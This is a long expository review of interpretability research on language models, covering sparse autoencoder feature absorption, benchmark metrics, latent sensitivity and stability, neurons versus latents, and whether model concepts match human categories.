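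Their absorption rate starts from the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly. It counts those on which none of the main latents fires and one other latent, aligned with the probe, affects the model's answer much more than any other latent does. This strict test misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents jointly produce the effect. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the original token hardly affects the answer. Even so, the researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including smaller sets of SAEs for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents.

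### How SAEBench measures absorption

SAEBench is a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Its absorption test replaces the yes-or-no count with a proportion. Let $p$ be the probe's direction for a letter, with length 1, and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$. That latent contributes $z_i\, (d_i \cdot p)$ to the letter's representation. Adding up these contributions for the main latents, including any from a split, gives $M$. Adding them up for the absorbing latents gives $A$. Where the main latents account for less of the letter's direction than the model's own vector contains, the score is

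$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}.$$

Otherwise it is zero. If the main latents contribute 2 and the absorbing latents contribute 6, the score is 0.75. The final figure is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

This version captures partial absorption. It also works at every layer because it skips the ablation step, but without that step it doesn't check whether the model uses the absorbed information. The benchmark's settings also let any other latent that contributes a positive amount count as absorbing, so some of the score may come from ordinary overlap between directions. The score is therefore better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many words a particular latent misses.

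Absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that some stay general while others specialise, had the best absorption scores, which declined only slightly. Over the same range of sizes, automated interpretability scores generally improved. The latents in a larger dictionary can therefore be easier to describe but less reliable at detecting the concept described.

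The way SAEBench scores interpretability helps explain this. A language model describes a latent, and then a model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the latent from a set of 14. Two of these have the latent's highest activations, two come from across its activation range, and ten are random. The random ten will seldom include a rare concept, so a latent could fail to activate on half of the concept's occurrences and still get a perfect score. Flawed descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored so well for the same reason.

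Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent behaves correctly. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, note that an overall reconstruction score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly, as long as the other latents compensate, which they do exactly in absorption.

### How reliably latents fire on similar text

First letters are convenient to test, but few people need a latent that detects them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested latents of every kind, without choosing the concepts in advance. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires on text similar to the text that activates it. This is a form of recall in which examples define the concept, so the score doesn't depend on how well someone has described the latent.

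For each latent, the researchers searched 2 million tokens and collected 15 short excerpts that activated it: the ten with the highest activations and five others sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts that shared whatever the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. They measured the latent's sensitivity as the share of ten new texts that activated it.

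The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, dropping those that were too rare to supply 15 examples and those that stopped firing on too many of their own examples once the excerpts were shortened. Most of the remaining latents did well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) with 0.2 or less.

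A low score would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, so the team asked people to judge 102 texts without telling them where each came from. Each text appeared next to real examples for a latent with a high interpretability score.

| Text shown to the judges | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
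| Another real example for the same latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New text written for a different latent | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

So the judges found the failed texts nearly as convincing as real examples. The check was small, and one of the paper's authors helped with the judging, but the judges weren't told the source of each text, which limits the bias this could introduce. Some low scores probably came from how the new passages were written. Eight of the highly interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the likely problem was that the passages opened with the target words, leaving no context before them.

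The 6% figure applies only to latents that are fairly common and work on short excerpts. Latents that are rarer or depend on longer context could do better or worse. The study also doesn't show why a particular latent fails. One possible cause is absorption, and another is that the latent follows a consistent rule that the judges couldn't see. In that second case, "indistinguishable" would describe the limits of human judgement, and the latent would have a sharp boundary that people don't recognize.

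Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAEBench designs, even in Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested structure reduces absorption.

Measuring recall as well as precision matters most when someone wants to use a latent as a detector. Tian and colleagues imagine a latent that seems to detect harmful requests. Reading the text that activates it would test its precision, but wouldn't show how many harmful requests it misses.

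### What neurons still offer

These failures don't show that neurons fit human concepts better than latents do. Polysemantic neurons are common, and many of the neurons in earlier sections had low precision on ordinary text. A fair comparison would measure precision and recall for neurons and latents on the same concepts in the same model, but no existing comparison fully does this.

SAEBench comes close to testing this. It trained 1-sparse probes for 35 tasks, including professions, languages and news topics, and every SAE clearly beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. But those coordinates aren't MLP neurons and don't form a privileged basis, so the result provides little evidence about neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, and the transcoder features did better. However, the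 comparison measured how recognisable a unit's activating text is, which doesn't test recall.

Arora and colleagues asked which units can explain the model's behaviour compactly. They found a small set of neurons that explains how the model chooses between verb forms. This contradicts a common belief that only SAEs give small circuits (sets of connected units that account for a behaviour). They attribute that belief to two choices in earlier work.

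The first change was to use the activations immediately after the nonlinearity, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, after its second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. The second change was to the method for estimating each unit's importance. The usual method averages several noisy gradient calculations. Replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, for this estimate only, closed the remaining gap.

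Neurons also have practical advantages. They are part of the model, so researchers don't have to train a second network or account for its reconstruction error. Researchers can also follow the same neurons through training, while an SAE may need retraining as the model changes.

The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily match simple concepts. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions from 257 important ones and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Yet one neuron in the "Dallas" group had the description "primarily Houston", and one in the "say Austin" group had a description about words ending in "un". The group names fit what the neurons did for this question,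 but they would have low precision as labels for everything that makes those neurons fire.

Neurons are a serious alternative to latents for studying how a model reaches an answer. The evidence leans towards latents for finding a single unit that matches a given concept, mostly because they have higher precision, though their recall is lower.

### Would another autoencoder find the same latents?

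A model has one set of neurons, but researchers can train any number of SAEs on it. If the latents reflect the model's own categories, they should be roughly the same across SAEs.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired each latent in the smaller run with one in the reference to maximize total similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each.

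| SAE for Gemma 2 2B | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Shared under the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (keeps a fixed average number of latents) | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU (the standard design) | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even in the best case here, more than half of the latents had no close match. Agreement between the two pairings doesn't mean much by itself. In one pair that appeared in both pairings and had moderate similarity, the first latent's description was about medical topics and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both descriptions were about comparative words, often followed by "than".

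The study varied the amount of data, so it doesn't directly test whether two equally good runs agree. Without a second 500-million-token run, we can't know how close to 100% two such runs would get. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less, so the reported figures could be too high.

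Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different latents. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and tend to lie in small groups of directions that recur across runs. Different SAEs may capture the same space but divide it into different latents. If so, the model represents something real in that space, but the individual latents, and any names for them, depend on the run.

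Unstable dictionaries can still be useful for detecting known concepts. In the same study by Ghosh and colleagues, 1-sparse probes on the smaller runs did about as well as on the reference. Two SAEs can each have a good latent for French and differ in most of their other latents. But people chose the concepts in that test, and the probe picked the best latent for each. Someone who reads through a dictionary to discover what categories a model uses has no such guide, so their findings depend much more on chance differences between training runs.

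### The model's category or the autoencoder's

Tian and colleagues point out that a neuron is part of the model, while a latent is a learned approximation of something in it. If a neuron fires on both French text and French names, that is a fact about the model, even if the category seems awkward. But if a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short", the sparse autoencoder may have introduced the exception.

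Latent 6510 almost certainly misses "short" because of how the SAE divides up the model's activation. The probe found the "starts with S" direction in the model's own activation for "short", and the ablations showed that the model uses that direction when it names the letter. The latent's misses are therefore not evidence that the model has a strange concept of the letter S.

Researchers can run a similar check on any latent with low recall if they have labelled examples. They can train a linear probe on the same activations and apply it to the members of the concept that the latent misses. If the probe detects them and ablating its direction affects the model's behaviour, the gap probably comes from the SAE. If the probe also misses them, the model itself may not group them with the rest of the concept, and finding the same gap in an SAE with a different size and random start would strengthen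 the case. A latent with low precision needs a different test, because an SAE can also merge things that the model represents separately. Researchers can check whether the model's output changes in the same way when the latent fires on each of them.

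## Whether models divide the world differently from people

A neuron may match a concept badly because the model divides the world differently from people. Or the model may have the human category, but spread over several neurons. The label may also be too vague, or too carelessly applied, for anything to match it well. Precision and recall can be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

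| Reading of a poor match | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model uses another category | A different description predicts the neuron's firing on new text better than the label does, and interventions change the output in the way that description implies |
| The model has the human category, but not in one neuron | A probe on the whole layer detects the concept even against closely matched negatives, and changing activations along the probe's direction changes behaviour |
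| The label is unclear or wrongly applied | People disagree about the same tokens on which the neuron and the label disagree, and careful relabelling raises the scores |

More than one explanation can apply to the same neuron. The passive-verb neuron in Pythia may score too low because the labels exclude some participles, but it also responds to "by", which is not a verb however the text is labelled.

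### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The clearest case of a model using a different category from people's comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white pieces, and a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the mover's own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves, then used probes to test whether its activations recorded the state of the board. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly, but nonlinear probes did well. When the researchers changed the activations to alter a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new board. The model evidently tracked the board, but apparently encoded it nonlinearly.

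Neel Nanda found in 2023 that linear probes worked well once he relabelled each piece as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. These categories suit the task better because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

A simplified example with two variables shows why the colour probes failed. Let $m$ be 1 if a piece is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let $p$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

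| Whose piece ($m$) | Who moves ($p$) | Colour of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| mine (1) | Black (1) | black |
| theirs (−1) | White (−1) | black |
| mine (1) | White (−1) | white |
| theirs (−1) | Black (1) | white |

A linear probe gives each row a score $um + vp + b$. A probe for "mine" needs only $m$, but no threshold can separate the two black rows from the two white rows, because the scores average $b$ over each pair.

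Researchers who had run only the linear colour probes might have concluded that the model didn't track the pieces at all, while those who had run only the nonlinear ones might have concluded that it had the human category in a complicated form. Both conclusions would have been wrong, as the better labels "mine" and "theirs" showed. But these are also human categories, and Othello players surely use them, so the result shows that the model differed from the researchers' choice of label, not from people in general. Othello is also an unusually easy setting, since there are few facts about the board and few plausible ways to describe them.

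### Clusters in BERT

Nobody has such a list for ordinary language. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead derived the groups from the model's activations. They ran news sentences through BERT, took the vector for each word in context, and sorted about 210,000 of these vectors into 1,000 clusters by proximity. Then they compared the clusters from the last layer with existing sets of linguistic labels. A cluster counted as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label.

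Parts of speech matched the most clusters, 30%, followed by capitalisation at 23%. No other set of labels matched more than 10%, and WordNet matched only 3.9%. When the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, such as a single class for all verbs, the share rose to 50%.

The 90% rule behind these figures is lenient because it tests only precision. BERT had one cluster of decimal numbers for percentages and another for sums of money. Both count as matches for "cardinal number", though each covers only a small part of that concept. A rule that also required high recall would have matched far fewer clusters. Using a BERT-based classifier to assign the part-of-speech labels may also have increased the number of matches.

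The clusters depart from the standard labels in three ways:

- Some are finer. A standard tagger marks a name as a person, while BERT's clusters separate baseball players from soccer players. Others divide animals into those of land, sea and air.
- Some combine several properties, such as adjectives that also contain a hyphen.
- Some have no relation between the words that the annotators could identify.

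The last of these is the best candidate for a category foreign to people, and it was the least common. Three annotators read a random 279 of the clusters and judged 243 of them, or 87%, to be meaningful. BERT's categories therefore matched what people could recognise much better than they matched the linguists' tag sets. The 87% may be too high, though, because the annotators could invent a label for each cluster after seeing it, and the experiment with random directions showed that people find themes in most groups of neighbours in BERT's space. Dalvi and colleagues also allow that BERT may have learned relations that people can't grasp, in which case some of the other 36 clusters could reflect those relations.

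People can recognise a category and still reject it. One cluster contained "Moms" and "Granny" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex. A neuron with that boundary would score badly on the label "female relative" because of an association in the training text, which would be obvious to anyone who read the false positives.

The study clusters whole vectors, so it provides little evidence about single neurons. It also fixed the number of clusters at 1,000. With only 100 clusters, the percentages and the sums of money would probably have merged into one cluster that fits "number" much better.

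### Concepts without words

Hewitt and colleagues take a stronger position by assuming from the start that human and machine concepts differ. Their best evidence comes from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern on the board that people have not yet identified. In chess, Schut and others (2023) extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that went beyond existing human play and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title.

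The chess result is good evidence that a machine can have a useful concept before people do. It is also evidence that people can learn such a concept, so we may be able to understand a category even if we have no word for it. A language model's categories are much more likely than AlphaZero's to resemble ours, because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, while a language model learns from text that people wrote in words that already divide the world in human ways.

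As a remedy, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words. They trained new entries in a model's vocabulary, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of these words stood for human notions, the length of a response and the diversity of several responses, and prompts containing them produced the intended results. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good response. The experiments show that a new word can let people refer to something in the model, but not that English had no way to describe that thing already.

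Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough. They concede that a long description might be possible for any concept, but answer that it is awkward to use, as English would be if speakers had to define "house" every time they mentioned one. That is a fair point about convenience, but a clumsy description works as well as a neat one for testing a neuron, provided that two people who read it would label the same tokens.

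### The cat, the car and the V shape

Many apparent mixtures may have a simple description that nobody has tried. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an early image model, and fires on cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual account, given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that the two have no underlying feature in common, as far as anyone can tell. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped to establish this view, disputed it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape.

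The reported predictions of this explanation hold up. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann is a particularly useful contrast because a neuron for animal faces should fire on it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

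The essay makes a similar argument about language models. *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the case of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. It looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words inside. Another neuron responds to the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. Most readers will know this feeling, though English has no word for it.

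Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, the things a neuron detects are together because each is related at least to its neighbours in the chain, whereas superposition would put things together because they rarely interfere with one another.

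A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. Someone who has already seen a neuron respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself" can keep looking until they find a link, whereas a proposed V shape can be tested by whether it predicts the response to a new picture. A fairer test of the link would use copies of the model saved during training. If "diy" connects the two, the neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase. The link should also predict responses to other text that nobody has checked yet.

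In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports a similar exercise on GPT-2 XL. Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons in 2023, but now classifies about 70% of a random sample of 500 as having one main meaning.

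These percentages can't be compared with precision scores. Suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, with 600 firings on its main job, 300 on offshoots of that job and 100 on other things. The neuron has one main job, but a name that describes only that job has a precision of 0.60. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda makes a similar objection, that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and several of its examples still look polysemantic. thezvi thinks the work is solid but partly overstated, and notes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The technical companion paper had not appeared when IBTimes UK published its report.

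The essay gives anyone who calls a neuron polysemantic more to prove. Cammarata attributes apparent polysemanticity to weak tools as well as to the design of older models. In image models with newer designs but the same size and training data, the essay reports that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in InceptionV1. If that result holds up, some of the oddness that researchers attributed to neural networks in general was particular to InceptionV1. Cammarata must still accept that "V shape" and "cat" are different concepts. The neuron may have a single coherent meaning and still fail every test of the concept that people first named it after.

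### Evidence for shared categories

The 2025 ExpertLens study supports the view that models and people have similar categories. It found a set of neurons for each of a range of concepts, and the relations between these sets closely matched people's judgements of how similar the concepts are. For example, if people think a cat is more like a dog than like a hammer, the neurons for "cat" tend to have more in common with those for "dog" than with those for "hammer".

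This is evidence about how concepts relate to one another, but it doesn't establish where their boundaries lie. If every animal's set of neurons also fired on words about vets, cages and food, the sets for "cat" and "dog" would still resemble each other more than either resembled the set for "hammer", yet each would have low precision for its own animal. Because the result concerns sets of neurons, it is also consistent with models having human categories but no separate neuron for each one.

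The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is a broader argument for shared categories. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful, because most details of a thing don't affect anything far away. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas matter across a room, but the path of a single molecule doesn't. Any system that learns to predict the world, whether a person or a neural network, should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries.

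In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems behind the hypothesis didn't prove its main claims. Even a proof that the world contains such summaries wouldn't show that every learner finds them, or finds them at the same level of detail. Hewitt and colleagues reject the related view that differences between models and people will vanish as models grow. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and they expect the differences to increase once machines do things that people can't.

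For naming neurons, the level of detail matters most. "Sport" and "athlete" are both natural categories, and the natural abstractions hypothesis doesn't predict which of them a neuron will match. The neurons that turned out to detect sport in general are therefore not evidence against the hypothesis, and they are little evidence for it. The same is true of BERT's cluster for German place names.

### When people disagree about the label

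A neuron can't match a human category more closely than people match one another. In a 2026 study of word senses, lexicographers who assigned fine dictionary senses to words in context reached a kappa of only 0.600. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck.

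Disagreement between people can greatly lower a neuron's score. Suppose two lexicographers read 1,000 uses of a word, and each assigns a certain sense to 300 of them. By chance they would agree on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2$, or 58% of the uses. A kappa of 0.600 then means that they agree on 83.2%, which leaves 168 disagreements, or 84 in each direction. Both assign the sense to the same 216 uses. Now take a neuron that fires on exactly the 300 uses that one lexicographer chose. Measured against the other's labels, its precision and recall are both 216/300, so its F1 is 0.72 even though it matches one person's category exactly.

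The annotators who judged BERT's clusters had much the same difficulty. Their agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful had an average kappa of 0.61, just above the boundary between "moderate" and "substantial" on the usual scale.

Researchers can check whether unclear labels explain a neuron's errors by having two people label the same tokens and scoring one person against the other. If the neuron does about as well against each person as they do against each other, its errors give no reason to suspect an unfamiliar category. Unclear labels should produce errors on borderline cases, whereas a neuron with its own boundary will also make errors on tokens that everyone labels the same way, such as treating a stadium as an athlete.

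### Concepts and firing regions as sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the concept $C$ and the unit's firing region $F$ as sets of inputs and compare how they overlap. A firing region is therefore itself a concept, whether or not people have a name for it. Calling a unit polysemantic then means that its region covers several concepts on a particular list, though it might cover only one on a different list.

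The theory separates three degrees of match, which extend precision and recall:

- **Detection:** $F$ contains all of $C$, so recall is 1. Precision can be anything, and a unit that always fires detects every concept.
- **Separation:** $F$ and $C$ are the same on the available data, so precision and recall are both 1.
- **Approximation:** $F$ and $C$ agree, up to a small error, across the whole space of possible activation vectors, including regions where the data has no examples.

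The athlete data could test only separation, because it contained nothing but names.

Defining a concept by its members merges any two ideas that have the same members. In a dataset where every hockey player is Canadian and nobody else is, "hockey player" and "Canadian" are the same set. People would still treat them as different ideas, and only new examples could separate them.

Zhang and colleagues then ask when a single unit can separate a concept. A ReLU unit fires when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. If it fires on two points, it also fires on every point of the straight line between them, and the same goes for points on which it stays silent. The smallest region that contains a set of points and all the lines between them is their convex hull, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. If $D$ is everything in the data outside the concept,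 one unit can separate $C$ exactly when

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing.$$

The two rubber bands must not touch or overlap, because the unit would have to both fire and be silent at any point the hulls shared. The line over the second term means that the band's edge is included.

The colour labels in Othello fail this test. In the simplified version with $m$ and $p$, the black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The line segment joining the two black cases crosses the one joining the two white cases at (0, 0). The label "mine" passes because its two cases lie on one side of the square and the two cases for "theirs" lie on the opposite side.

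Several units that must all fire together can do more. They can separate $C$ whenever

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing,$$

so the concept's hull has to avoid the other points but no longer has to avoid the lines between them. In the Othello example, the line between the two black cases misses both white ones, so two units are enough. One fires when $m - p + 1 > 0$ and the other when $p - m + 1 > 0$. Each of them fires on both black cases and one white case, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, and looks like a poor colour detector. Both fire together only on black.

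A poor match can come from the shape of the data, with no strange category involved. Each unit can draw only a flat boundary, and some familiar concepts may not have one. For some concepts, requiring several units to fire together does not solve this, however many there are. If the members of a concept form a ring around something else, units that all fire for every member will also fire for the thing in the middle.

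The theorems establish whether a suitable unit could exist, not whether training would produce it. Their results also depend on the layer, because an earlier layer can rearrange the vectors so that a later one can separate them. Meeting the condition means little with few examples, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can usually separate any few hundred points from any few hundred others, whatever their labels. The single-unit condition also applies to GELU neurons with a positive threshold, but not directly to the neurons of newer models whose activation is the product of two terms, since those neurons' firing regions can have curved or multiple boundaries.

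### Why finding and naming can disagree

A researcher can look for the unit that best matches a given concept, or for the concept that best describes a given unit. Zhang and colleagues show that these two searches can produce different pairs of units and concepts.

Suppose a unit fires on all 100 tokens about tigers in a text, on all 300 tokens about cars, and on nothing else. For "tiger", its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.40. If every other unit has a lower F1 for "tiger", a search for the tiger unit will return this one. But the best name for it is "car", with a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. Someone who started with the concept "tiger" and someone who started with the unit would therefore name it differently, even if both calculated the scores correctly.

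We can check whether a model's units can represent a concept such as "tiger" by finding every unit that fires on all tigers, then finding every input on which all those units fire. These inputs always include the tigers. If they include nothing else, the available units can represent the concept exactly. If they also include cars, no combination of those units separates tigers from cars.

The researchers measured this kind of disagreement on artificial data made of 12 overlapping clusters of points. They used sparse autoencoders with ReLU and Top-K latents, where Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. For some concepts, the round trip returned a region that contained another whole concept. The best latents for those concepts had a different best name 83% of the time in the ReLU autoencoders and 80% in the Top-K ones. For concepts that lay inside another concept's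 region and contained no other concept, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%.

The hierarchy among the latents in that experiment was an artefact, since the artificial labels had no broader and narrower categories. It appeared because the regions for inner clusters tended to spread outwards over their neighbours. A researcher who found such a hierarchy in a real model could easily mistake it for the way the model organises meaning.

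### The theory on trained autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether combinations of latents match concepts better than single ones. On artificial data, one ReLU latent was enough to match a cluster at the edge, with an F1 of 1 in the best case. For a cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. Both results agree with the theorems, but the researchers trained each autoencoder from ten random starts and reported the best.

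Real data gave smaller gains. In photographs, five latents raised F1 for "tench", a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. In restaurant and shop reviews, three latents raised F1 for "one-star sentence" from 0.541 to 0.590. The review labels apply a human category wrongly, because each sentence took the star rating of its whole review. "We went on a Tuesday" counts as a one-star sentence if it appears in a one-star review. No latent should match a label like that, so the low F1 even with three latents is probably due more to the labels than to the embeddings.

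For 13 of the 15 image and review categories, the best score with a ReLU autoencoder came from several latents together. When the researchers also included Top-K autoencoders, a single Top-K latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the K most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on the other latents, which gives the region where it fires a more flexible shape. These results suggest that whether a concept has its own latent depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

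The test that came closest to examining a language model's own categories used 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and the first-letter task. For each letter, the researchers considered the latents that fired on at least 70% of the words starting with it, and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. The set of tokens it fired on roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases and was usually broader. The set for "b" included "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents were generally more likely to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. They might be described as detecting "this letter near the start", which is easy to understand but isn't a category anyone would have tested.

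The selection rule accounts for part of this. It requires a recall of 70%, which excludes precise but narrow latents. Chanin and colleagues often found such latents on the same task in autoencoders with few active latents. The preference for second letters is harder to explain this way, because nothing in the rule favours it. A description of the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary, so even the better label was incomplete.

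Human categories that nest inside one another rarely stayed nested in the autoencoder. For example, every word that begins with "tw" also begins with "t", but the region for "tw" ended up inside the region for "w". Of 58,104 nested pairs, 0.8% stayed nested in the same way, and in 39% both concepts had the same latent. On this evidence, the researchers reinterpret absorption as an overlap between two of the autoencoder's categories, because about half of what an absorbing latent fires on doesn't begin with the letter.

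The latents did better in the other direction, when the researchers started from a latent and looked for the smallest one that covered most of its tokens. Some pairs made obvious sense, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. Where the covering latent was reasonably specific, 70% of pairs made sense in this way. Combinations of latents also produced a few categories that no single latent had. One latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting fired together on "add", "insert" and "delete", which a programmer would recognise as the basic ways to change a list. Other pairs fired together 18 times as often as expected by chance but had no identifiable meaning.

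Zhang and colleagues argue that the same analysis applies to a model's own neurons, but they ran it only on autoencoders, which may draw different boundaries between concepts than the model does.
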